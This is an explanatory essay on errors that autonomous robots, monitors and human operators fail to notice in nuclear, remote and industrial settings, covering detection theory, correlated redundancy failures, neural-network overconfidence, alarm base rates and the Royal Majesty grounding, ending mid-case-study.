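# Errors that autonomous systems and their operators do not notice, in industrial and remote settings

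## What an unnoticed error is, and who could have noticed it

Autonomous systems are machines that sense their surroundings and choose at least some of their own actions. Companies and research bodies use or are testing them in places where people cannot work easily or safely, such as nuclear plants, offshore platforms, the seabed and space. A human operator normally supervises from a distance. When a machine fails in an obvious way, it stops or sounds an alarm, and the operator deals with the problem. But sometimes a machine keeps working with wrong information about its surroundings while its internal checks all pass and the operator's screen looks normal, so nobody has a reason to step in.

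### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes faults, errors and failures, terms that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a programming mistake or a burst of radiation. An error is the wrong value or decision that the fault produces inside the system. A failure is the wrong result in the world. Many errors never cause a failure, because the program overwrites the wrong value or never needs it. *RFM-HRI* (2026), a dataset on the failures of medical robots, gives a typical robot error, in which the navigation system calculates an incorrect position. This can happen while the robot is standing still, before anything has gone wrong in the room.

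Avižienis and colleagues call an error "detected" if a message or signal indicates its presence, and "latent" if nothing does. That distinction concerns only the machine, while the narrower term "unnoticed" also depends on the operator. An error is unnoticed if the system keeps working and raises no alert, and the operator does not know that anything is wrong. If the operator spots the mistake on a camera image, the error has been noticed, even though the machine's checks have found nothing.

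Research papers more often use the phrase "silent failure", meaning a failure that no alarm or error message reports. In recent robotics papers, a machine that fails silently keeps operating. This can confuse anyone reading older work, because in the 2004 vocabulary a silent failure means that the system delivers no output at all. Engineers sometimes design systems to fail in this older sense, since a computer that stops sending output can do less damage than one that keeps sending wrong values.

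Barak Or (2026) defines the recent usage precisely in *Silent Failures in Physical AI*. He imagines a checkpoint between the program that proposes a movement and the motors that carry it out. Software at the checkpoint can let the action through, change it, block it, substitute a fallback or refer the matter to a person. A "silent physical-action failure" occurs when the checkpoint lets through an action that would not be permissible in the true state of the world, or that the available evidence was too weak to justify. Because weak evidence is enough, a robot that drives on stale data and hits nothing has still had a silent failure, though in the older vocabulary no failure has occurred. The definition also leaves out the operator, so a failure can count as silent even if the operator sees the problem.

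Or offers all this in a literature review written under the name of STATE16, where he is founder and chief executive. The review's main conclusion is that autonomous machines lack a complete layer of software for authorising their actions. A company in this business could profit from that conclusion, but the definition is still useful.

### A robot that sorts nuclear waste

A glovebox is a sealed container with thick gloves built into its wall that let a worker handle radioactive material inside. Sellafield, the nuclear site in north-west England, has about 700 of them, some up to 60 years old, according to the BBC's *Robotic arms could aid nuclear 'glovebox' clean-up*. Sharp objects can pierce the gloves, which is one reason to use a robot instead. Sellafield Ltd's July 2025 news story *RrOBO* describes people remotely controlling a robot arm inside two active gloveboxes.

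*Designing for Error Recovery in Human-Robot Interaction* (Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin, 2026) is a position paper that uses the glovebox as an example to discuss more independent robots. It reports no experiment, but the setting is realistic. Nobody knows exactly what a sealed canister holds, or how contaminated it is, until someone opens it and empties it into the box. The items are then sorted by how the site must dispose of them, and some need cutting up or repacking first. The viewing windows are small and often clouded. The paper lists "incorrect categorisation of waste" among the errors for this job.

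Suppose, then, that the canister contains a short piece of contaminated pipe. The robot's camera looks at it through a clouded window, the software labels it as ordinary scrap metal, and the arm puts it in the container for scrap. (The pipe is invented; the setting is Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin's.)

A robot's reliability depends heavily on whether anyone notices its errors. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin point out that people do well at many tasks because they recover from their mistakes. In their simplified calculation, if a first attempt goes wrong 5% of the time and the recovery also fails 5% of the time, only 0.25% of tasks end badly. But recovery can only start once someone or something detects the error. If half the errors go unnoticed, the same calculation gives about 2.6%, roughly ten times as many bad outcomes, and if all of them go unnoticed, it gives 5%.

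### How the wrong label gets in and travels

An autonomous machine repeatedly senses its surroundings, estimates what is there, decides what to do, and acts. The estimating step produces the state estimate, the system's computed picture of itself and its surroundings. A wrong value can enter at any step. According to Avižienis and colleagues, once the error reaches one component's output, the next component takes it as input, and the first component's failure becomes a fault for the second.

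In the glovebox, the trouble starts with sensing, because the clouded window blurs the image even though the camera works properly and delivers its pictures on time. A monitor, meaning software or hardware that watches the system and decides whether to raise an alert, will not detect the problem if it only checks that the camera is connected. A monitor that measured image sharpness could raise an alert, but in an old glovebox it might do so all day, and Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin warn that people start to ignore automated reports when there are too many of them. The operator sees the same blurred image through the same camera. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin think more cameras would not solve this, because visibility is poor for cameras both inside and outside the box. They suggest looking again from another angle, through a part of the window that is still clear. Sometimes the robot itself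 blocks the view. *RoboTwin* (2025), which describes a system for controlling a robot using a virtual copy of it, notes that object detection fails when the robot comes between the camera and the object.

The fault becomes an error when the estimating step turns the blurred image into a label. The image was visibly poor, but the label "scrap metal" looks the same whether it came from a clear picture or a bad one. The software may attach a confidence score, but that score can be high even when the label is wrong. Position estimates have the same weakness. Lanegger, Oleynikova and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Your State Estimator Has Lost The Plot* that the software can settle on a wrong position while its residuals, the differences between what the sensors report and what the estimate predicts, stay small. Information of another kind could expose the wrong label. A radiation detector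 near the gripper might give a reading too high for scrap, unless the metal of the pipe shields what is inside. An operator who knew the old plant might recognise the fitting on the end of the pipe, if he saw the pipe and not just the software's label.

The system then decides to put the item in the scrap container, which is correct given the label "scrap". A monitor that checks this decision against the sorting rules will pass it. The monitor could also check against a list of the canister's contents, but this job has no such list, which is why the sorting is necessary.

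Or works through a similar chain for a warehouse robot fetching a pallet. At 1.2 metres a second, the robot needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a quarter of a second for processing and a 20-centimetre margin. Its view is blocked, so it can rely on only 0.8 metres of clear floor, but an out-of-date map shows the aisle as free. The planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle. A filter for harmful instructions passes the command because fetching a pallet is not harmful, and the motor controller accepts the speed because it treats the map as valid input. Each check works properly, but none of them covers the map.

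The arm then grips the pipe, lifts it and releases it over the scrap container, and the readings from its joints and motors are as expected. Those readings can reveal some mistakes. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) studied simulated robot tasks that had failed but that the software had recorded as successes. The joint data revealed almost every failure that changed the weight the arm was carrying, though the differences were tiny and the simulation contained no sensor noise. Only the task of inserting one part into another showed a real gap between what the joint data and a camera revealed. The mislabelled pipe would be harder still to detect from joint data, since the arm carries exactly the object it picked up and puts it exactly where the plan required.

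At this point the error has become a failure, and others may follow. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin note that small problems can compound if nobody detects them. For example, if the robot cuts up the pipe as though it were clean metal, it could contaminate items that it had sorted correctly.

### What the two observers have to go on

The system's own monitors and the human operator might each catch the wrong label, but they work with different information. A monitor compares numbers from inside the system with preset limits or rules. The operator can draw on everything he knows about pipes, old plants and how robots go wrong, but he depends on what the screen shows him.

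The operator's display often shows the machine's own estimate of its state. Operators who maintained JET, a British nuclear fusion experiment, by remote control worked from a live three-dimensional model alongside camera pictures. *Synthetic Viewing for Remote Handling Facilities* explains that the model took the robots' positions from their own position sensors. It also describes plans for a windowless radioactive "hot cell" in Sweden, where sensors would be few and prone to failure and the display would show operators the cell's "probable state". Fusion for Energy's *Virtual reality guides engineers to perform ITER maintenance works* reports that the software first developed for JET will also serve ITER, the large fusion reactor under construction in France, and quotes the vendor as saying that the software plays a part in the clean-up at Fukushima.

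Engineers know that these models are not exact. In ITER's *The promises of "synthetic viewing"*, from about 2013, the engineer in charge of remote-handling control advises against trusting a model for the last 20 or 50 millimetres, because parts of the machine shift over time. *Development of the structural simulator* reports that the virtual views generally treat the equipment as rigid, ignoring the effect of forces on its structure. These errors are a few centimetres at most, and people who know about them can allow for them.

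An operator cannot catch a wrong label by checking a display built from that label. *The Ballad of the Bots* (2024) describes an approach, for a case developed with Sellafield Ltd, in which semi-autonomous robots gather data for a virtual copy of the site, and the operator uses the copy to understand the site and direct the robots. The study itself used a simulated site. If a robot labels the pipe as scrap, the operator will see scrap in the virtual copy. Live video gives him evidence that does not depend on the label, although in the glovebox it still comes through the clouded window.

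Nuclear workers have asked for more than one camera view, and *Design and Evaluation of a Collaborative Teleoperation Interface for Multi-Operator Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes an interface designed to meet that request. It shows views from three fixed cameras and a camera on each of two robots, along with battery levels, collision counts, and the drone's signal strength and radiation readings. This is a lot of information by the standards of the field. The radiation reading might suggest that a pipe is mislabelled, but battery levels and collision counts would not.

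An operator can miss an error even when the display shows what they need to see. Pagliara, Petrone and colleagues (2025), in *Improving dependability in robotized bolting operations*, tested a robot that tightens bolts on pipes, with an operator who must approve each step. In one test they shifted the robot's estimate of the bolt's position by 4.3 centimetres. Their script had the operator approve the wrong estimate, see the mismatch on camera as the tool approached the bolt, and take over by hand. The test shows that a person can recover from such an error with this equipment, but because the noticing was scripted, it doesn't measure how often a person would notice one. An unplanned error in 20 trials of tightening the bolt under manual control is more telling. The only failure occurred when the arm collided with itself, and the experienced operator was unaware of it although the display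 showed the arm's full posture. This was one event with one operator, so it can't be used to estimate how often operators miss such errors.

The error with the bolt was also easier to notice than the error with the pipe. When a tool misses a bolt by four centimetres, the mistake shows on camera sooner or later, but a pipe fits in the scrap container just as well as scrap does. Pagliara and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in their own system, where the operator can mark a step complete while the joint is still faulty by some standard that the instruments do not measure.

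### What industrial and remote sites add

Industrial plants have alarms because they produce far more signals than people can follow, according to *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026), which was written for a particle accelerator. It warns that floods of alarms and false alarms can make matters worse. The usual example is the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* reports that two operators had to deal with 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before it. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary of the investigation by Britain's safety regulator, adds that the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut.

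Most of the time, though, an automated plant is quiet. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) observes that automation leaves control-room operators disengaged until an alarm suddenly makes their role critical. An unnoticed error triggers no alarm, so nothing prompts them to re-engage. In the glovebox, the operator may have watched the robot sort several hundred items correctly before it reaches the pipe, and the pipe will look like another correctly sorted item.

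Remote work adds a delay between what happens and what the operator sees. If the delay is long, the arm may already have let go of the pipe when the operator sees it being lifted. The ITER article gives a tenth of a second as the limit for a usable view. *Task-Oriented Edge-Assisted Cross-System Design for Real-Time Human-Robot Interaction in Industrial Metaverse* (2025) reports that expert operators noticed lag when they inspected replica reactor tiles with a remote arm, which can make precise control harder. Delay matters less for the glovebox, because the control desk can be close by.

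Telemetry, the data that a remote machine sends back, matters more for the pipe. Designers choose what to send, and if they send the label and the position but not the image, the operator cannot question the label, however alert he is. Nobody is on site to make up for what the telemetry leaves out. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* warns that when companies move control to a central room, operators can lose their hands-on overview of the real plant. A worker with his hands in the gloves could turn the pipe over, feel its weight and hold it up to a clear part of the window. Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin suggest that people may be the best source of error reports in a team of humans and robots, and they want the interface to let people report errors back to the machine. To report the mislabelled pipe, the remote operator would need some view of it other than the robot's label.

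## When no internal check can reveal an error

Better software would catch some of the errors that both a machine and its operator miss. Other errors leave no trace in the data the machine collects, so no program that works only from that data can find them. Engineers and statisticians have worked out several limits on what a machine can learn about its own mistakes, but each limit depends on assumptions that may not all hold for a real robot.

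### Errors that look like a real change

Many machines check themselves by comparing their sensor readings with their state estimate. In the usual notation, x is the true state and the readings are y = Cx + e, where the matrix C gives the readings that error-free sensors would produce in each state, and e is the error. The software calculates the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, and then the residual r = y − Cx̂. A large residual means the readings are inconsistent with each other, so the monitor raises an alert.

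Suppose a drone is hovering at 100 metres and has two altimeters, one reading 101 metres and the other 100. The best estimate is the average, 100.5 metres, which leaves residuals of +0.5 and −0.5. A monitor with a limit of 0.3 metres would raise an alert. Now suppose both altimeters read 101 metres. The estimate is 101 metres and both residuals are zero, so the monitor raises no alert, even though the error in the estimate has doubled from 0.5 metres to 1 metre.

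The same thing happens whenever the error has the form e = Cz, meaning that it changes the readings exactly as a real change z in the state would. The readings are then y = Cx + Cz = C(x + z). The software estimates the state as x + z, which fits the readings exactly, so the residual is zero. If only part of the error has this form, the residual shows only the rest. For example, if the two altimeters read 1 metre and 0.8 metres too high, the estimate is 0.9 metres too high, but the residuals are only +0.1 and −0.1 metres, which ordinary sensor noise could hide. With a single altimeter, the residual is always zero, so the check cannot detect any error.

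Two altimeters can easily have the same error. Many altimeters calculate height from air pressure, and if someone enters the wrong pressure for ground level, their readings all shift by the same amount. A third altimeter of the same kind would show the same wrong height and make it look better supported. Similarly, comparing two positions failed to reveal an error on the cruise ship Royal Majesty in 1995, because both positions came from the same compass and speed log.

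### Two situations with the same record

The altimeter check looks at one moment at a time. A more ambitious monitor could look at the whole history of the readings and use a model of how the system moves. Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2012), in *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems*, worked out what even such a monitor must miss. They studied attacks on power grids and water networks, and they call an attack u undetectable if there are two starting states, x₁ and x₂, for which

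y(x₁, u, t) = y(x₂, 0, t) at every time t.

If a system that starts in state x₁ and comes under attack produces the same record of readings as a healthy system that starts in state x₂, no monitor can tell the two apart. This is because a monitor is a fixed procedure that always gives the same verdict on the same record. A monitor that raised an alert for the attacked system would also raise a false alarm for the healthy one.

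This definition applies with or without an attacker. The symbol u stands for any unknown disturbance to the system's motion or its readings, and Pasqualetti and colleagues point out that this includes genuine component failures, such as downed power lines, leaking pipes, and broken pumps and sensors. These failures are less likely to be undetectable than an attack, because the attacker in their model knows everything about the system and chooses a disturbance that leaves no trace, whereas a broken part would have to produce one by accident. The theory therefore identifies which failures would be invisible, but not how often they happen. A shared cause, like the wrong pressure setting, makes such an accident much more likely.

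A "dynamic" monitor, which uses a model of how the system moves, can catch some errors that a "static" monitor, which checks each set of readings separately, would miss. If both of a drone's altimeters jump by a metre within a hundredth of a second, a static monitor finds nothing wrong. A dynamic monitor can calculate that the drone would have had to climb at 100 metres a second, and reject the readings. But if both altimeters read a metre too high from the start, the record is exactly what a healthy drone one metre higher would produce, and the dynamic monitor misses the error too. It also misses a slow, steady drift, which looks like a slow climb, unless another instrument measures vertical speed.

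Pasqualetti and colleagues demonstrate the advantage of a dynamic monitor over a static one in a standard test model of a power grid with 14 nodes. The monitor receives the power at every node, the flow along every line and the angle of one generator's rotor. Earlier research had shown that an attacker could fool a static monitor by falsifying as few as four of these measurements. A dynamic monitor catches any false measurement, even if the attacker falsifies everything except the rotor angle, because it can reconstruct the state of the whole grid from the rotor's movement over time and compare every other reading with that reconstruction. But the rotor angle must itself be correct, and the monitor cannot establish that from the same data, so someone has to protect that sensor by other means.

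Detection also depends on what the monitor measures. In a smaller model with three generators, the monitor receives only the angle and speed of the first. Pasqualetti and colleagues constructed two disturbances that made the other two generators unstable while the first ran normally. Replacing the speed reading with a measurement from another part of the grid helps, but some disturbances remain undetectable if nobody knows the state of the grid when they begin.

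Knowing the starting state would also help a robot. In the second part of the work, Pasqualetti and colleagues design a dynamic monitor whose residual stays at zero only if there is no disturbance, provided that the disturbance is detectable in principle and the monitor starts from the correct state. If the monitor starts from a guess, it needs time to settle, and a disturbance that fades quickly enough can pass unnoticed before then. A disturbance that resembles ordinary sensor noise can also go undetected. A drone that starts its monitor at a surveyed take-off point could therefore detect that its altimeters read a metre too high, but one that starts it in mid-air could not.

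These theorems apply to linear systems, in which effects add up. A robot that sorts objects by camera is not linear, so the formulas do not apply to it, but the argument about identical records does. If a contaminated pipe and a clean one produce the same picture through a clouded glovebox window, no program can distinguish them from that picture alone.

### Backups that fail on the same cases

If one check cannot find every error, an obvious response is to add another, as Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin recommend. They refer to the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, in which each safeguard is a slice with holes and an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. More slices should mean fewer accidents. They apply the same idea when they multiply a 5% error rate by a 5% recovery failure rate to get 0.25%.

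The multiplication is correct if the second 5% was measured on tasks that had actually gone wrong. But Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin take it from the idea that people can recover from errors about as well as they perform tasks in the first place. That assumes the cases that caused the first error are no harder than average to recover from.

Suppose instead that one item in ten lies behind the clouded part of the window. The software that labels the items gets half of these wrong and makes no other mistakes, so its overall error rate is 5%. A second program checks the labels using the same camera. It also fails on half of the clouded items and no others, so its failure rate on a normal mixture of items is also 5%. Both programs fail on 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5% of all items, which is ten times the 0.25% obtained by multiplying their overall rates. A third program of the same kind would reduce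 this to 1.25%, whereas multiplying the three overall rates gives about 0.01%.

This calculation is an example of a general formula. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied "N-version programming", in which several programmers write the same program separately and a computer runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. For each input x, they define θ(x) as the share of all possible programmers whose version would get that input wrong. In effect, θ(x) measures how difficult the input is. Two versions chosen at random will both fail on it with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the inputs gives

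probability that both fail = p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average failure rate of a single version and Var(θ) is the variance of the difficulty. In the glovebox example, p² is 0.25% and the variance is 2.25%, which add up to 2.5%. Failures are independent only if the variance is zero, meaning that every input is equally difficult. That is hard to believe of any real task.

Eckhardt and Lee assume that the programmers work independently. Even so, the programs tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are difficult for every programmer.

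A majority vote can fail to reduce errors. With three programs in the glovebox example, each program gets a clouded item wrong half the time, and so does the majority. The vote therefore fails on 5% of all items, the same as one program, whereas it would fail on about 0.7% if the programs' errors were independent. If each program failed on 60% of the clouded items, the majority would fail on about 65% of them, and voting would be slightly worse than using one program.

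Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of independence in 1986 as *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program from the same specification, without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because using the same set for all of them could have filter out shared mistakes. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million test cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

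Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 gave correct answers in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and in two of those cases eight failed at once. The blog post *Reliability via N-version programming* (The Shape of Code, 2026) gives 127 as the number of joint failures expected if the programs failed independently. On a measure of how far a result is from chance, Knight and Leveson needed a score above 2.33 to reject independence, and they obtained 100.51.

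Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four students assumed that they could compare two angles by comparing their cosines, which is true in exact mathematics but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. More than one student forgot a possible arrangement of the points when checking whether three points lie on a straight line. Every shared fault found in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher does not explain them. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had been hardest, which fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation.

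Comparing the outputs of two programs can reveal an error when their wrong answers differ, but not when they are the same. Knight and Leveson describe the Airbus A310, which uses two programs to control its slats and flaps and disconnects the system if their outputs differ by too much. If both programs gave the same wrong answer, the system would stay connected and nobody would have a reason to look for an error. Knight and Leveson counted a version as failing if any of its 241 results was wrong, so some of the 1,255 cases in which versions failed together may have involved different wrong answers, which a comparison would detect.

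The experiment was controversial. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accuse some supporters of N-version programming of making inaccurate statements about their work. Their original conclusions were cautious. They tested only one problem, with short programs written by students. Their result means that reliability may be lower than the simple calculation predicts, but they stated explicitly that it does not make N-version programming useless.

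A recent repeat supports both parts of that conclusion. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the same specification to AI coding systems from several companies. Of the 69 programs produced, 48 passed the entry tests. Across a million cases, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115 if failures were independent. Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times on average, while a group of three failed 131 times on average, and about two thirds of the possible groups of three never failed. Had failures been independent, the average for a group of three would have been less than one. Ron and colleagues trace many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. Knight and Leveson did not think their specification was to blame for the faults they found, but a specification can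 cause shared errors just as easily as a common misunderstanding of geometry can.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, using 12 language models and 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement possible if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, that share fell below 30%. Using different models helped more than changing the programming language or the wording of the request. An engineer who adds a second learned model to check the first should therefore choose one from a different source, but should still not multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong.

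When failure rates are low, it is impractical for a company to test whether its backups fail independently. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, they should fail together once in 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli conclude that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable systems, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

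### Confident answers to unfamiliar inputs

An engineer can also program a robot to stop and call the operator whenever its confidence score for an answer is low. This only works if the score drops for inputs unlike the program's training data, known as out-of-distribution inputs.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a common type of neural network can be highly confident about inputs very unlike those it was trained on. A ReLU network uses an operation that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. It calculates a score for each possible answer, and a standard formula, softmax, turns the scores into confidences. With only two answers, the confidence in the higher-scoring one is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is the difference between the scores. A difference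 of 1 gives a confidence of 73%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%.

The proof depends on the shape of the function the network computes. Each operation either leaves a number unchanged or replaces it with zero, so the network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the scores follow straight lines. Multiplying all the numbers in an input by a larger and larger factor eventually moves it into a region that stretches to infinity, where it stays. From then on, the difference between the two scores changes at a constant rate, so it grows without limit in favour of one answer or the other. If the difference is 1 at some distance and grows in proportion, it will be 5 at five times the distance and 10 at ten times the distance. The confidence rises from 73% to 99.3% and then to 99.995%, even though the input looks less and less like the training data.

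The theorem requires that no two answers have scores that change in exactly the same way within a region, a condition that Hein and colleagues consider almost certain to hold in a normally trained network. It also requires inputs that can grow without limit. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to camera images, although Hein and colleagues report that networks can also give confident answers to meaningless images. Nor does the theorem cover a picture taken through a clouded window, which may be only slightly unusual.

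Adjusting the scores afterwards does not solve the problem. A common method divides every score by a constant to make the network less confident. If the constant is 5, a difference of 5 between two scores becomes 1, and the confidence falls from 99.3% to 73%. But at a difference of 25, the adjusted confidence is back to 99.3%. Rejecting low-confidence answers does not help either, because the confidence is high. Hein and colleagues show that another design, the radial basis function network, avoids the problem. It bases its scores on how close the input is to known examples, so its confidence drops to an even split between the answers when the input is far from all the examples.

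Hein and colleagues also suggest a way to train ordinary networks to be less confident. Half of each training batch is random noise, and the network is penalised for being confident about it. The method also searches for small changes to the noise that make the network most confident, and penalises confidence on the altered noise too. This greatly reduced confidence on noise and on unrelated images without making the network much worse at its original task. But it does not change the straight-line behaviour behind the theorem. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, show the same weakness in a related method that trains on examples of unfamiliar data. Confidence falls as the input moves away from the training data, then rises again further out.

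Rashid and colleagues' remedy is to add an extra answer that means "none of the above". Its score uses the squares of the network's internal values, while the ordinary scores use the values themselves, so the extra score eventually grows faster. For instance, suppose that at distance t from the data the best ordinary score is t and the extra score is t²/10. At t = 5, the ordinary score is higher (5 against 2.5), but at t = 20 the extra score is higher (40 against 20). Rashid and colleagues prove that the network can never approach complete confidence in an ordinary answer far from the data, and that in ReLU networks "none of the above" almost always has the highest score far enough away.

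The guarantee applies only to inputs far from the training data. For unusual inputs closer to it, the method relies on training with examples of unfamiliar data, and only tests can show how well that works. Other remedies also have weaknesses. Methods that model the training data itself can assign a high probability to images of something else entirely. Bayesian networks, which account for uncertainty about their own settings, do not necessarily become as uncertain as they should. Rashid and colleagues also note that layer normalisation, a step that keeps a network's internal values within limits, prevents confidence from growing without end. Many newer networks include this step, so the theorem does not apply to them in its original form. But the limit on their scores may still be high enough to allow 99% confidence.

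Even a perfectly accurate confidence score would not catch every error. If 99 out of 100 objects that look like a certain pipe are clean scrap and the other is contaminated, a program that labels each one "scrap" with 99% confidence has the correct score but still mislabels the contaminated object.

### Rare errors and frequent alerts

An operator can also miss an error that does raise an alert, if the alert arrives among hundreds of false alarms. The number of false alarms per real error depends partly on the monitor and partly on the base rate, which is how often errors occur.

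A hypothetical monitor catches 95% of errors and raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases where nothing is wrong. If there is one error per 1,000 cases, then 100,000 cases contain 100 errors, and the monitor catches 95 of them. It also raises 4,995 false alarms in the other 99,900 cases. Only 95 of the 5,090 alerts, or about 2%, are correct, so an operator would have to investigate more than 50 alerts on average to find one real error. At that rate, the operator may well start to ignore the alerts, which would make the monitor little better than having none.

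Catching more errors would barely increase the share of alerts that are correct. Even if the monitor found all 100 errors, only 2% of its alerts would be correct. To raise that share to half, engineers would have to reduce the false alarm rate from 5% to about 0.1%. They usually do that by making the monitor less sensitive, so it misses more errors.

The same monitor looks much better when errors are common. At the 5% error rate in Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin's example, half of its alerts would be correct. So a test with many deliberately created errors can make a monitor look far more useful than it will be in normal service. Improving the robot also makes the monitor's alerts less trustworthy, because real errors become rarer while the opportunities for false alarms stay the same.

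Alerting the operator only when two monitors agree can greatly increase the share of alerts that are correct. If the monitors' mistakes are independent, both raise a false alarm in 0.25% of normal cases and both catch about 90% of errors, so roughly 27% of alerts are correct. But shared causes weaken this check as much as they weaken backups. If the false alarms come from the clouded part of the window and follow the same pattern as the failures in the earlier example, both monitors raise a false alarm in 2.5% of normal cases, and only about 3.5% of alerts are correct.

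The absence of an alert still provides some information. In the original example, the monitor misses five errors among about 94,900 cases without an alert, so the chance that something is wrong falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 19,000. But this assumes that the monitor catches 95% of all errors, including the kinds that nobody thought of when testing it. It catches none of the errors that leave no trace in its data, so the absence of an alert is no evidence that those errors haven't occurred.

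### Information from outside the system

All these limits apply to a machine that works with a fixed set of data, but a measurement with a different source of error can overcome them. A laser that measures the drone's distance to the ground does not depend on the air pressure setting, so comparing its reading with the altimeters' would reveal the missing metre, at least over flat ground of known height. In the power grid, one trustworthy rotor angle likewise made the error detectable.

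Eckhardt and Lee's formula for shared failures shows how different the second measurement needs to be. When different cases are difficult for the two checks, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance, which measures how far the difficult cases overlap. Suppose the camera fails on half of the items behind the clouded part of the window, a radiation detector fails on half of the items with thick metal shielding, and each group is a tenth of the total. If shielded items are no more likely than others to lie behind the clouded part, 1% of all items are in both groups. Both instruments fail on a quarter of those, or 0.25% of the total. This is Wallbridge and Lopez Pulgarin's original figure, now with a physical reason to believe it. If the difficult cases never overlapped, the two instruments would never fail together.

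A robot can also act to learn something, for instance by pushing an object or moving its camera. Pasqualetti and colleagues prove that in linear systems, adding such a test signal does not make any undetectable attack detectable, because the response to the signal is the same with or without the attack. If the drone with the wrong pressure setting climbs 10 metres, both altimeter readings rise by 10 metres and the error remains. But test signals do reveal some simpler problems, such as an attacker who plays back old sensor readings. Similarly, an operator could discover that a camera image has frozen by moving the arm and seeing that the picture does not change.

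The result also assumes that the sensors stay the same. A robot may bring a marking into view by turning a pipe over, or it can move a radiation detector from the outside of the pipe to the open end, where the shielding no longer blocks the reading. These actions are valuable because they produce new measurements, which the theorem does not cover.

Some errors are discovered only later. A radiation survey of the full scrap container, for example, could reveal a contaminated pipe that the robot put there by mistake, and the site could still stop the container from leaving. Later checks can also be used to estimate how many errors the monitor misses, which its own records cannot show. Missed errors produce no alerts, so someone has to inspect a sample of the cases that seemed fine. With one error per 1,000 cases and a monitor that catches 95% of them, finding a single missed error would take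 about 19,000 inspections on average. At an error rate of 5%, it would take about 360.

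## What accident investigations found at sea, in space and in industry

When an unnoticed error does enough damage, investigators examine the logs and recordings and question the people involved. Their reports can trace the error back to long before anyone knew about it. Such errors developed in very different ways in six accidents, which involved a cruise ship, a spacecraft, a lunar lander, a fuel depot, a radio antenna and an oil pipeline. The spacecraft and the lander controlled their own movements. In the other four cases, people shared control with automatic equipment.

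### Two positions from one set of instruments

The Royal Majesty left Bermuda for Boston just after noon on 9 June 1995 and ran aground near Nantucket Island at 10:25 the next evening. The ship was about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. None of the 1,509 people on board was hurt, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report on its investigation, gives the fullest account.

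An autopilot steered the ship along a programmed route, using positions from a GPS receiver. If the receiver lost its satellite signals, it switched to dead reckoning, calculating each new position from the last known one and the ship's compass heading and speed. Dead reckoning doesn't account for wind or current, so a ship that drifts sideways gets further from its calculated position over time.

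After the accident, the cruise line's staff found that part of the cable to the GPS antenna had come loose. A logging device on the bridge took its course readings from the GPS receiver, so its record shows roughly when the receiver lost the satellites. At 12:52 pm on 9 June, less than an hour after the ship left the pier, the device began alternately recording courses of 197 and 0 degrees, while the ship was heading 333 degrees. Apart from one plausible entry at 1:09 pm, this pattern continued until after the ship reached Boston. The receiver had therefore been dead reckoning for almost the whole voyage.

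To catch bad positions, the autopilot did its own dead reckoning and sounded a loud alarm if the result was more than 200 metres from the GPS receiver's position. This check works well as long as the receiver has satellite signals. Once the receiver was dead reckoning too, both calculations used the same compass and speed log, so they gave almost identical answers, as NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1995) explains. This was a common-cause error, like the one in the two altimeters set to the wrong air pressure. An alarm for leaving the planned route did not sound either, because it measured the distance from the route to the GPS position. The autopilot was steering to keep that false position on the route, which let the real ship drift west.

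The receiver signaled the change by chirping for a second, like a wristwatch, and showing "DR" and "SOL" on its small screen. It also marked its data as invalid and closed a switch that could have set off an external alarm. But the receiver was in the chart room, behind the officers' console, and the installer had not connected anything to the switch.

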